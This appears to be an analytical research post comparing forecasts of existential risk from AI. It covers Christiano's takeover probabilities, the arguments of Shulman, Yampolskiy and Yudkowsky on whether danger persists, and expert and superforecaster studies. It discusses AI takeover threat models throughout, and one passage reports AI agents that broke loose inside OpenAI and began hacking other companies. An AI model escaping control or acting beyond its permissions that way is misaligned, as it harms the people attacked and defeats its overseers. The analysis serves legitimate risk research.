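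| Any AI takeover | 22% | 15% + 7% |
| Most humans die because of a takeover | 11% | Inside the 22% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as war or terrorism, because of AI or the rapid change after it | 9% | Outside the 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% + 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way during rapid technological change | 15% | Outside the 22% and the 20% |
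| Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% + 9% + 15% |

The 46% and the 20% differ because many of the disasters Christiano has in mind leave most people alive. Most people survive the first ten years in half of the 22% he gives to takeover, which is 11 percentage points. The 15% for other mistakes covers people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. Together these account for the 26-point difference. By "most humans" Christiano meant more than half, so even the 20% isn't an estimate of extinction.

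Christiano's estimates of two kinds of takeover are the closest his list comes to a forecast of what happens after people build AI that doesn't seize power. He gave a 7% chance that the systems people build don't take over but design more capable ones that do. He gave an 85% chance that the first generation doesn't take over, so the chance of a later takeover in that case is 7/85, or about 8%. If all the other disasters on the list strike before the second generation could take over, only 61% of futures get that far, and the figure rises to about 11%. So Christiano thought AI built by AI was somewhat less likely to take over than AI built by people, though still far from safe.

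The 7% entry refers to "some day" and has no deadline, but it is included in the 46%, which covers only ten years. When a reader asked about this, Christiano replied that almost all of the takeover risk falls within ten years of powerful AI, and that his views weren't precise enough to separate the two periods.

He gives no estimate for year eleven onward. His answer suggests that he expected few takeovers that late, but it doesn't cover wars, terrorism or a slide into dystopia, which account for 24 of the 46 percentage points. In the 54% of his futures where people avoid an irreversible mistake for ten years, they might then be safe for good or might face new dangers every decade, so his total for all time could be anywhere above 46%.

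*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, in 2027. It gives Ege Erdil's median date for the full automation of work as 2040. The ten years that Christiano's list covers would end in 2037 if counted from Kokotajlo's date and in 2050 if counted from Erdil's. That leaves 50 to 63 years before 2100 for which the list has no forecast, so his 46% would need something added for those years before it could go in a table of risks by 2100.

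### What the later safety depends on

Christiano's figures account for the efforts he expected people to make to prevent a takeover. If nobody made any such effort, he thought the chance of takeover by AI that humans build would be about 50% instead of 15%. If the neglect continued indefinitely and nothing else went wrong, he thought the chance of an eventual takeover was perhaps 80 to 90%.

Those two numbers imply a later risk. Of the 50% of futures that survive the first generation of AI without any effort, between three fifths and four fifths end in a takeover afterward:

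(80 − 50)/50 = 60% and (90 − 50)/50 = 80%.

With realistic efforts, the corresponding figure is around 8 to 11%. Precaution therefore cuts the first risk by more than two thirds and the later risk by more than four fifths. On these numbers, Christiano expected the danger to fade through continued work, some of it probably done by AI, rather than by itself once the first powerful systems have behaved well. He warned that "no effort" is hard to define and may not describe a coherent possibility, so the 80 to 90% should be given little weight.

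All of his numbers are rough. He told readers to treat them as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Only the 15% for takeover by human-built AI had much to do with his own work. Because his answers could vary this much, the gap between 15% and 8% is weak evidence that he saw later generations of AI as safer.

### Christiano's estimates in 2026

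When Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he switched to estimating risk over calendar periods. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures imply that the risk grows: if the first year passes safely, the risk over the following two is 11.5%, which averages about 6% a year. He thought AI companies might fully automate AI research within several months to several years, and that superintelligence might follow within six months.

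By November he sounded more worried. When Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, asked him for the risk of a takeover within the next 6 to 12 months, he answered that it looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". Constantin (2026) turned this into a point estimate in the headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. But his September figure of 4% is also closer to 10% than to 1% in relative terms, since 4% is four times 1% and 10% is only two and a half times 4%. He may have raised his estimate in those two months, or described the same one more loosely.

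He was clearer about the risk without precautions. If developers moved at full speed, he told Patel, it would be significantly more than 10% over the year. *EconoTimes' Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) gives his figure as close to 50% over three years if the companies take no proactive steps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, also summarizes Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if the industry moves as fast as it can.

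In 2026 Christiano gave 15% with the precautions he expected and about 50% without them, the same pair of figures he had given in 2023 for takeover by human-built AI. He had attached no date to the 2023 figures, but by 2026 he was applying them to the next three years. He seems to have changed his mind a lot about when the danger would come and only a little about how dangerous the transition was, although the events differ slightly and the match may be a coincidence.

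The 2026 figures stop after three years, so they can't be used to update Christiano's 2023 view of the aftermath, but the interview does contain an argument about it. As Patel summarizes the plan, no single current method has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving. If they succeed, they could presumably keep working on the problem for their successors, but Christiano thinks humanity would find it hard to recover if they fail.

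### Shulman's case for lasting safety

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI and catastrophic risk, thinks it "quite likely" that the rate of existential catastrophe will approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives. *Time of perils*, an encyclopedia entry last edited in October 2022, uses his influential argument for this view as its main case that the period of danger will be short.

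Shulman gives seven reasons. Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters. Cheap detection, barriers and sterilization would stop pathogens, and better technology would let neutral countries live through a nuclear winter. Local production would shorten supply chains, so an economy could regrow after a disruption. Settlements in space would survive disasters on Earth. Aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI. Finally, advanced technology would make policies stable, so the same AI police could enforce a treaty against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

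The first five reasons mainly concern disasters that strike a place or a population and then end. They matter less against a hostile AI, which could follow people into space or attack a small supply chain as easily as a large one. Shulman's case against that risk, which dominates most recent forecasts, rests on two reasons: aligned AI and stable policies. Thorstad left aside whether AI could end the time of perils, so these two reasons go beyond the ones he rejected.

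The argument about stability has a more general form. Shulman expects the world to bounce around until it falls into some situation that lasts. Suppose that in each century there is a chance *c* of a permanent catastrophe and a chance *s* of reaching permanent safety, and that otherwise the next century is just as uncertain. The chance of ending in safety is then

*s*/(*s* + *c*).

If each century brings a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance of lasting safety, the world reaches one or the other after 3.3 centuries on average, and it reaches safety two times out of three. If the two chances are swapped, the average time is the same, but the world reaches safety only one time in three. Expecting the world to become stable soon is therefore a reason to expect a short time of perils, but not a reason to expect it to end well, since a worldwide dictatorship with perfect AI police would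 also be stable.

Shulman puts the chance of reaching a robustly safe state at more than 50%, and believes that Ord does too. Ord's published figure is about one in two for both surviving and making good use of the future. Shulman gives no separate figure for this century, so his estimate doesn't show how much of the remaining risk falls within it and how much comes later.

Shulman was replying to a post that argued for discounting the distant future because humanity may not survive to enjoy it. He said this would require more than 99% confidence that no safe state is attainable. He cited the climate economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that when the right discount rate is uncertain, the lowest plausible rate matters most in the long run. The same reasoning applies to survival when the level of risk is unknown. If a 1% risk in every century and no risk at all are equally likely, the chance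 of lasting 1,000 centuries is just over 50%, and nearly all of that comes from the case with no risk.

This explains why a moderate chance of safety is enough for a very long expected future. If a safe civilization would last a billion years, a 50% chance of becoming safe still gives an expected 500 million years. The calculation doesn't justify the 50% itself, for which Shulman relies on his list of seven.

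### Yampolskiy's case against it

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, holds nearly the opposite view. He thinks people who build superintelligence would have to control it perfectly and forever, which he considers impossible.

Reports of Yampolskiy's estimate vary widely. Windows Central's *Will AI end humanity?* gives 99.9% as his probability that AI ends humanity, and TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* gives 99.999999%. These figures put humanity's chance of avoiding that outcome at one in a thousand and one in 100 million, respectively. Yampolskiy explained in September 2026 that the digits don't mean anything. In an interview with The Great Simplification (2026), he said his 99% means that it is impossible to build a superintelligence that people control. He compared this to building a perpetual motion machine, which he said anyone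 would give zero odds.

Yampolskiy's time frame is equally loose. On the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, Lex Fridman asked him for the chance that superintelligence destroys civilization. Yampolskiy asked over what period, and Fridman suggested a hundred years. Yampolskiy replied that this was like asking whether people could write the most complex software ever made without bugs on the first try, and keep it free of bugs "for a hundred years or more". He called this a "perpetual safety machine". He accepted that defenders could keep up for a while, but not indefinitely, because they have to protect everything and an attacker needs only one weakness. He added that humanity wouldn't get a second chance, unlike an ordinary hacking victim, who can get a new password.

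Yampolskiy's reasoning applies to later centuries as much as to the present one, so surviving the first hundred years would not make the next hundred any safer. Any constant yearly risk makes a fatal failure almost certain eventually. For example, a risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years.

But a constant risk adds up to 99.9% within a century only if it is about 7% a year, and TechRadar's figure would require about 17%. The need for perpetual success explains why control might fail eventually, but not why it would fail soon. Yampolskiy's argument for early failure is that nobody has a method that works even now. According to Info-Tech, he reasons that companies are only a few years from superintelligence and that nobody knows how to control it. He told The Great Simplification that companies would probably get there in 2027, but then said only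 that AI might begin improving itself around that year and that he didn't know how long the process would take. He thinks that once people lose control, it is "a question of time" before the AI acts against them, which leaves the date of the catastrophe open.

Shulman's argument suggests that the weakest step is the assumption that the risk stays constant. If the risk fell fast enough, as in Ord's example, humanity would have a good chance of never suffering a catastrophe. AI systems might lower the risk by getting better at finding one another's faults. Yampolskiy expects it not to fall, because the systems would keep learning, modifying themselves and meeting hostile people, and because the gap between their intelligence and ours would keep widening. He treats the proposal to use AI to make AI safe as a promise to work out the answer later.

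Yampolskiy's comparison with perpetual motion is also stronger than his evidence. Physical laws rule out perpetual motion, whereas he says he has shown, one by one, that the tools people would need to control a superintelligence are impossible, such as the ability to predict or fully explain its behaviour. If he is right, people can't guarantee that a superintelligence is safe, but that doesn't mean it will fail. Most things that people rely on have no proof of safety. He would reply that the damage from one failure is unlimited, which is a good reason not to take the risk but doesn't make the risk 99.9%.

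Yampolskiy expects longer lives and abundance if general superintelligence is banned but narrow systems that do one job, such as predicting how proteins fold, are kept. He wants the ban to be permanent because he thinks a pause would not be enough. He calls the ban easy, because "not doing things is very easy". Yet it would have to hold for as long as anyone could build a superintelligence, and a single violation could defeat its purpose. His objection to controlling AI therefore also applies to the ban, unless a forbidden training run is much easier for governments to notice than a hidden fault in a machine. He gives no probability that the ban would last.

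### Yudkowsky and Soares on a first success

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Like Yampolskiy's percentage, the title describes what happens if somebody builds superhuman AI, and it gives no date. Press coverage of the book put Yudkowsky's prediction above 99%. On the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, pointed to AI agents that had broken loose inside OpenAI and, by July 2026, had begun hacking other companies. Yampolskiy reads the same episode as confirmation that no enclosure will hold a capable system. The episode is evidence about how well companies control AI now, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if they learned to control it well.

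Yudkowsky and Soares see two forms success could take. Either nobody builds superhuman AI, in which case the danger lasts as long as somebody could, or somebody builds one that does what its makers want. Yudkowsky has argued that the second wouldn't be enough by itself, because a less careful group could build a deadly system soon afterward. The first group would have to use its AI for what he calls a "pivotal act", an action that stops anybody else from building an uncontrolled AI.

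Yudkowsky doesn't put a number on this argument. It resembles Shulman's point that aligned AI would block misaligned AI, but Shulman lists that as one of several protections that would build up over centuries, while Yudkowsky treats it as an urgent task for whoever succeeds first. Yampolskiy would object that the AI carrying out the pivotal act must itself never fail. So three writers who consider near-term catastrophe almost certain if people build superintelligence don't share a view of the aftermath, since Yudkowsky's argument allows for one success to protect everyone and Yampolskiy's doesn't.

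### Forecasts that stop within twenty years

Most of the figures that other prominent people gave in 2025 and 2026 cover a short period or have no deadline. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected several of them after Evan Hubinger, who leads Alignment Science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, estimated a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years. In September 2026, according to Semafor, he called a 10% risk of extinction "a not unreasonable estimate". His two estimates are compatible because catastrophic harm includes more than extinction.

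| Forecaster | Event | Period | Estimate | Average annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | 3 years | 15% | 5.4% |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | Human extinction | 10 years | Over 10% | Over 1.1% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Catastrophic harm to humanity | 20 years | 20% | 1.1% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | No deadline | 25% | – |
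| Elon Musk | AI ends humanity | No deadline | 10 to 20% | – |

Rates this high would make catastrophe likely if they continued for long. Hubinger's minimum rate, held until 2100, would total about 54%. At Christiano's rate, humanity would have a 7% chance of still being in control after fifty years. Their short-range figures don't show whether they would accept those totals or expect the danger to peak and then fall, as Christiano did in 2023. Hinton says such numbers are "all just gut feelings", and Axios notes that a 10% estimate inside an AI company can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Someone who uses 10% that way may have no particular view of how the risk changes over time.

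Two estimates from the same person are more useful, even when they cover slightly different events. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said on the podcast *Doom Debates* that his overall p(doom) was about 12% and that he saw at least a 9% chance of human extinction by 2050. That leaves at most three percentage points for doom after 2050 and for doom before then that falls short of extinction. If all three points were for doom after 2050, his estimate of that risk, given survival until then, would be about 3%, and it would be lower if some were for the earlier period.

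One listener thought Buterin had put far too much of the total into early extinction, and offered 10% for extinction by 2050 and 60% for doom overall. Their estimates of extinction in the next few decades are almost the same, but the listener's overall estimate is five times Buterin's. The listener cited Christiano's 2023 list, in which the chance that most people die within ten years is only 43% of the chance that humanity ruins its future in that time. Some of the listener's other 50 points may therefore come from futures where people survive but lose control of what happens to them before 2050, though the figures don't show how many.

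Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI surpasses every human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, and Erdil puts it at around 20%. Neither considers that gap very large. According to Patel, they also disagreed about how well future AI systems would treat people they vastly outnumber and outthink, and about how much it matters that today's systems are mostly nice. They did not attach a probability of catastrophe to either point.

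Kokotajlo's group had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over by 2030, and he described what such a world might look like in a 2025 interview. If one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest systems, around ten minds would decide almost everything. The outcome could then depend heavily on what those minds value at the start. If their values were good and stayed good, people might be safe for a very long time. A flaw in one mind would be present in all of its million copies and might not become apparent for years.

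## Whether high near-term estimates go with low later ones

Someone who thinks AI may well cause a disaster this century might expect the survivors to be safe or to face the same danger again. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a follow-up to the forecasting tournament, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 22 people in April and May 2023 about the risk this century and afterwards. Eleven were domain experts concerned about AI, and eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The two groups read and argued about the subject for eight weeks and hardly changed their minds. At the end, the median concerned participant put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%.

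The groups were much closer on a question about the next thousand years. It covered a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: human extinction, a fall in population to below half its 2023 level, or typical well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale (the median country scored about 5.7 in 2020–2022). The table gives each group's median and, in brackets, the annual risk it implies.

| Group | Before 2100 | 2100 to 2200 | 2200 to 3023 | None of these by 3023 |
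|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 35% (0.56%) | 3% (0.047%) | 1% (0.002%) | 60% |
| Sceptics | 7.6% (0.10%) | 12% (0.14%) | 20% (0.035%) | 70% |

The concerned group estimates a 40% risk over the whole period, and the sceptics estimate 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) pointed out that even some people who doubt the danger see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. But the sceptics estimate a higher annual risk than the concerned group after 2100, about three times as high in the twenty-second century and more than fifteen times as high after that.

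The wide definition affects the sceptics' figures most. Of the 7.6% risk they estimate before 2100, about 6.5 percentage points come from low well-being and less than 0.1 from extinction. Low well-being can end and recur, so treating everyone who avoids it until 2100 as a "survivor" is only approximate. The concerned group's medians for the three routes to extinction before 2100 add up to 15.5%.

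### The estimates side by side

The next table compares this study with the other sources. It gives ranges for the thousand-year study because the later risk can be calculated in two ways, by adding the later periods or by subtracting the near-term risk from the total. The two results differ because medians from separate questions needn't add up to 100%.

| Forecaster | Event | Near-term risk | Later risk | Later risk given survival | Share of all risk that falls later |
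|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | Bad outcome from AI | 35% by 2100 | 4–5%, to 3023 | 6–8% | 10–13% |
| Sceptics | Bad outcome from AI | 7.6% by 2100 | 22–32%, to 3023 | 24–35% | 75–81% |
| Toby Ord | Existential catastrophe, any cause | 17% by 2120 | 33%, no end date | 40% | 67% |
| Tournament experts | Extinction, any cause | 6% by 2100 | 44%, to 6261 | 47% | 88% |
| Tournament superforecasters | Extinction, any cause | 1% by 2100 | 49%, to 15,000 | 49% | 98% |
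| AI experts, assuming AGI by 2070 | Extinction from AI | 6% by 2100 | 1%, to 2200 | 1.1% | 14% |
| Superforecasters, assuming AGI by 2070 | Extinction from AI | 1% by 2100 | 2%, to 2200 | 2.0% | 67% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey (means) | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 14.4% within 100 years | 1.8%, no end date | 2.1% | 11% |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | 15%, by AI that humans build | 7%, by AI that AI builds | 8% | 32% |
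| Vitalik Buterin | Extinction by 2050, then any doom | At least 9% by 2050 | At most 3%, no end date | At most 3% | At most 25% |
| Evan Hubinger | Human extinction | Over 10% in ten years | – | – | – |
| Roman Yampolskiy | AI destroys humanity | 99% or more, no firm date | – | – | – |

Most well-known estimates would look like the last two rows. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a single figure or range, with no dates, for each of eight prominent people, from Geoffrey Hinton (10 to 20%) to Yampolskiy (99.9%). Of the eight, only Christiano has a later figure in the table, and it covers only takeover.

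The concerned group can fairly be compared with the sceptics, and the tournament's experts with its superforecasters, because each pair answered the same questions. Comparisons between studies are much less fair. The tournament's later risks of 47% and 49% are close to a half only because the later date is each group's median year of extinction. At each group's average rate, the later risk over the 923 years from 2100 to 3023 would be about 13% for the experts and about 5% for the superforecasters. The experts' 13% is roughly twice the concerned group's figure, even though it excludes disasters that most people survive. But it also includes causes other than AI, so the two groups may not disagree about AI.

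Ord's 40% is the hardest estimate to compare because it has no end date and covers every cause. He expects most of that risk to fall within a few centuries, which would put his later risk well above the concerned group's, even when theirs is measured over a thousand years. His definition also includes a permanent loss of control in which people live comfortably, whereas Rosenberg and colleagues counted only human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. One concerned participant lowered an estimate from 65% to 55% partly because an AI that took over might keep people alive.

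People who think near-term risk is high disagree about later risk, with views ranging from near safety to no safety. The concerned group expects the annual risk to fall by a factor of 60 to 80 after 2100, while the tournament's experts expect it to fall by a factor of five. Ord expects either an existential catastrophe or lasting security within a few centuries, and sees a substantial chance of catastrophe after this century. Yampolskiy expects no security if people ever build superintelligence.

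A clearer pattern appears within each study, where the more worried group expects annual risk to fall more steeply after 2100. Among the less worried groups, the sceptics' annual risk falls by a factor of only two or three, and the tournament superforecasters' by about two and a half. The tournament's pandemic forecasts show the same pattern within this century. Clancy reproduces the final medians for an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. The experts put the chance at 1.22% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100, so their annual risk falls from 0.36% before mid-century to 0.05% after it. The superforecasters' annual risk barely changes, from 0.06% to 0.05%.

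The tournament's experts estimate a steeper fall in annual risk than the superforecasters do, but they start so much higher that their estimate for the years after 2100 is still about three times as high. The group with the higher near-term estimate gives the lower later one only in the thousand-year study and among the forecasters who assumed AGI by 2070.

### A falling forecast in a world that stays the same

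An estimate of risk can fall from one century to the next even if nobody expects the world to become safer, because survival is evidence that the world was already safe. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that every century carries a 40% risk or that every century carries a 1% risk. Her estimate for the first century is the average, 20.5%.

If humanity survives that century, her credence in the dangerous world falls from 50% to

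(0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 37.7%,

and her estimate for the second century is 0.377 × 40% + 0.623 × 1%, or 15.7%. After another safe century it is 11.5%, then 8.1%, and by the tenth century it is 1.4%. On paper this looks like a time of perils, but in neither world does the danger change.

The value of reducing risk now depends heavily on which reading of the forecast is right. Suppose people cut this century's risk by a tenth, whichever world they live in. In Thorstad's constant-risk model, this is worth a tenth of a century in either world, so it is worth a tenth of a century to the forecaster too. If she instead knows that the risk really will fall, from 20.5% to 15.7% to 11.5% and so on, she still expects about 50 future centuries, but the same cut is worth 1.3 centuries, thirteen times as much. This is because nearly all the extra survival in the first case comes in the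 dangerous world, where survivors face another 40% risk in the next century, while survivors in the second case go on to a safer century.

Clancy describes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which the danger itself eventually falls. A larger economy creates more danger each year, but a rich enough society spends so much on safety that the risk comes down. If that is right, faster growth could lower the total risk by shortening the dangerous period, even though it would make each year of that period more dangerous. Nothing reduces the danger in the forecaster's two worlds, where the passing of time only helps her find out which one she is in.

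In an online discussion of Thorstad's work, a commenter asked readers to imagine waking from cryogenic sleep in the forty-first century and to guess, before learning anything about that world, whether it was as dangerous as ours. Most people would probably say no. Another commenter pointed out that the thought experiment assumes humanity survived. The sleeper might expect less danger only because someone was still alive to wake her.

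### Whether this explains the concerned group's answers

The concerned group's estimate falls too steeply for moderate versions of this explanation. If the highest constant risk a forecaster considers possible is 40% per century, her estimate can't drop by more than two fifths from one century to the next, however unsure she is. The concerned group's estimate drops from 35% for the 77 years to 2100 to less than 5% for the following hundred, given survival.

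More extreme worlds can reproduce the figures. Suppose a forecaster gives 38% to a world where AI causes a bad outcome at a constant rate of about 3.2% a year, and 62% to a world with almost no danger. In the first world, the chance of a bad outcome by 2100 is 92%. Across both worlds, the forecast is 35% before 2100 and 3% in the next century, the same as the concerned group's medians. A 1.4% risk in the safer world, spread over the eight centuries after 2200, accounts for nearly all of the remaining 1%.

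Uncertainty alone could explain the answers, provided the participants thought AI was either almost certain to cause a disaster soon or almost harmless. But if AI is that dangerous, hardly anyone would be left after 2100 to show whether the risk had stayed constant. The medians would also look nearly the same if participants expected the danger to end after a single test, such as the first superintelligence. Distinguishing this view from a belief in constant danger therefore requires looking at the participants' reasons.

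Some of those reasons do treat a good outcome as evidence of a safer world. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants what they would think if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year by 2070. A concerned participant they call Stella gave a 1% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 if this happened and 19.8% if it didn't. The question excluded output from AI outside human control, so Stella reasoned that growth on that scale would mean people had learned to control very capable systems. A catastrophe would then require those methods to fail on stronger systems and the earlier systems to be unable to invent better ones. Her argument also applies to later risk, and it resembles Christiano's view that AI systems would build AI somewhat more safely than people do.

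Vincent, another concerned participant, drew the opposite conclusion, giving a 60% chance of catastrophe if the growth occurred and 13.9% if it didn't. Vincent saw rapid growth mainly as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. The concerned group split six to five on whether such growth would lower or raise the risk, so its members can't all have had Stella's reasons for expecting safety later.

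### Other explanations for the fall

The way Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants probably exaggerates the contrast. They wanted two groups that disagreed about AI risk *by 2100*. Imagine three people who all expect a 40% risk over a thousand years, but who place 35, 20 and 5 percentage points of it before 2100. The first would suit the concerned group, the third would suit the sceptics, and the second might not be invited. Recruiting this way favours people who expect the danger unusually early or late, even if most forecasters are somewhere in between.

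The concerned participants also came through referrals from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and from the effective altruism community. People in that community have discussed the time of perils for years. Because the eleven share friends and reading lists, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view separately.

When each group expects advanced AI largely explains when it expects the risk. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, but the sceptics thought AI would take much longer to master physical tasks and the last important jobs that need people. One sceptic, James, said he would see the risk very differently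 if the question were about the twenty-second to twenty-fourth centuries. The tournament's superforecasters also expected AGI to come late, giving it only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

Early arrival explains why the concerned group expects danger before 2100, but not why it expects so little afterward. Its members must also think the danger passes. The sceptics' risk estimates don't closely follow their own dates for AI displacing humans either. Their estimated annual risk peaks in the twenty-second century and then falls to a quarter of that level, whereas it would be highest after 2200 if they tied the danger to the moment of displacement.

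The groups' other answers suggest that the concerned participants expect AI to lead to either extinction or a flourishing world run with the help of superintelligence. Someone who expects those outcomes has little reason to expect much risk in 2150. The concerned group gave a median of 38% to a world in 2100 where powerful AI is in wide use and typical well-being is above 8 out of 10, compared with the sceptics' 13.5%. The sceptics put more weight on futures in which AI's long-term effect is still unsettled: widespread AI with middling well-being, powerful AI that isn't widely used, or no powerful AI. Their medians for these three add up to 56%, compared with the concerned group's 26%. If they expect people in 2100 to still be deciding what to do with powerful AI, they have good reason to expect much risk in 2150.

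That view depends on the good outcome being as permanent as the bad one. Extinction is permanent, but a world with a well-being score of 8 could still be ruined in 2300. Shulman's argument about stable policies is one reason to think a good outcome would last. The participants may have had a similar argument in mind, or they may have assumed without much thought that a civilization that had solved its hardest problem could handle later ones.

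The definition of a catastrophe can also shift estimated risk from later centuries into this one. The study's definition of existential catastrophe included a collapse that began before 2100 and never reversed. One sceptic raised an estimate after realizing that such a collapse would count even if the last people died in 2120 or 2220. This definition affects the estimates of existential catastrophe more than the thousand-year answers, most of which concern when people die or well-being drops.

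Carelessness about dates may have affected the survey of AI researchers and the Manifold markets, and it might also explain some of the fall in the other studies. The tournament experts' pandemic forecasts are weak evidence for this. They gave 5% by 2050 and 8.14% by 2100 for non-engineered pathogens, so their annual risk falls by a factor of three in mid-century. Better vaccines and earlier detection could cause such a fall, but it is surprising that the risk from an ancient danger would fall at almost the same time as the risk from a new one. This doubt applies less to the concerned group's answers, because they gave a separate figure for each period instead of a running total.

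The best explanation for the fall in the concerned group's estimates seems to be that its members expect AI to arrive early and to settle the outcome. Selection probably makes this fall look more typical of worried people than it is. Learning from survival also helps explain the fall for participants who reason like Stella, but it could explain it alone only if they were nearly certain of disaster in one world and of safety in the other.

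### Whether pessimists already expect a time of perils

Thorstad directs his argument at people who think existential risk is very high, about 20% a century, and he cited Ord's one in six and the 2008 Oxford poll as examples. A reader objected online that both figures are for this century only. The reader said he rarely saw estimates for later periods, and he doubted that the people who gave these figures thought every century would be about as dangerous. Another comment in the thread cited Ord's estimate of a one in two chance that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe.

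Thorstad agreed that many pessimists hold a time of perils view, and said his paper can be read as an argument that they probably should. He explained that the problem was wording. In an early draft he defined pessimism as a view about this century alone, but then he had to keep repeating that he was assuming constant risk, and readers of that draft complained. The reader suggested presenting constant high risk as a view somebody *might* hold, without attributing it to Ord or anyone else.

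Of the worried forecasters in the table, only Yampolskiy argues that the danger never eases, and he hasn't put a number on later centuries. But rejecting constant risk doesn't commit the others to a time of perils, which requires the risk to become very low and stay there. The concerned group's answers do fit a time of perils, with a risk of about 0.2% per century after 2200. The tournament experts' later rate is higher, at 1.5% per century. In Thorstad's model, surviving this century is worth 500 centuries at the first rate and 67 at the second, compared with five if a 20% risk continued forever. Because the experts expect only a partial fall in risk, near-term risk is far more important on their estimates than it would be if risk were constant, but far less important than on the concerned group's.

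### Two answers from the same person

At least two datasets could show whether individuals who give high near-term estimates also give low later ones. Every participant in the thousand-year study was asked about both periods, but Rosenberg and colleagues list individual forecasts only for existential catastrophe by 2100 and give the thousand-year answers as medians. For 2100, the lowest final forecast in the concerned group was 2.4% and the highest among the sceptics was 2%. Because the two groups' ranges nearly meet, it would make sense to ignore the labels and compare all 22 people directly, though a sample that small could reveal only a strong relationship.

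The tournament's anonymized data are more promising because many more people took part. Those with high near-term estimates should also give high later ones if people differ mainly in how fragile they think the world is, but low later ones if people differ mainly in when they expect the danger.

Anyone who runs this comparison should use later risk given survival, because a very high near-term estimate leaves little room for later risk.

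## How far the long-range figures can be trusted

A forecaster's answers for two periods show what she believes about later centuries, but not whether her beliefs deserve weight. Nobody can yet check a forecast for the year 3000, but researchers can check how well the same people, or people like them, did on questions that already have answers, and then consider how much of that skill would carry over to long-range forecasts.

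### The tournament's first results

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, on subjects such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts and found that superforecasters and experts working within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

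Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
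| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

In 2022, the median expert expected AI to win the gold medal in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. AI did so in 2025, five years earlier than the experts' forecast and ten years earlier than the superforecasters'.

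Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, and this time the experts were further off. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median expert had forecast 0.60 million and the median superforecaster 0.32 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while experts had forecast $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. Perhaps specialists expect faster progress in their own field than outsiders do, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for green technology. If so, the AI experts' better record on AI progress is only weak evidence that they also understand AI's dangers better.

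Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Neither rule is useful for forecasting extinction. Assuming no change means predicting survival every year, which is right until extinction happens, and there are no past human extinctions from which to extend a trend.

Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This removes the errors that differ between people, which is one reason to trust the medians that most studies of existential risk report. It can't remove an error that nearly everyone shares, and nearly everyone shared one on AI.

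When the institute sorted participants into four groups by accuracy, the more accurate groups did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of risk by 2100.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

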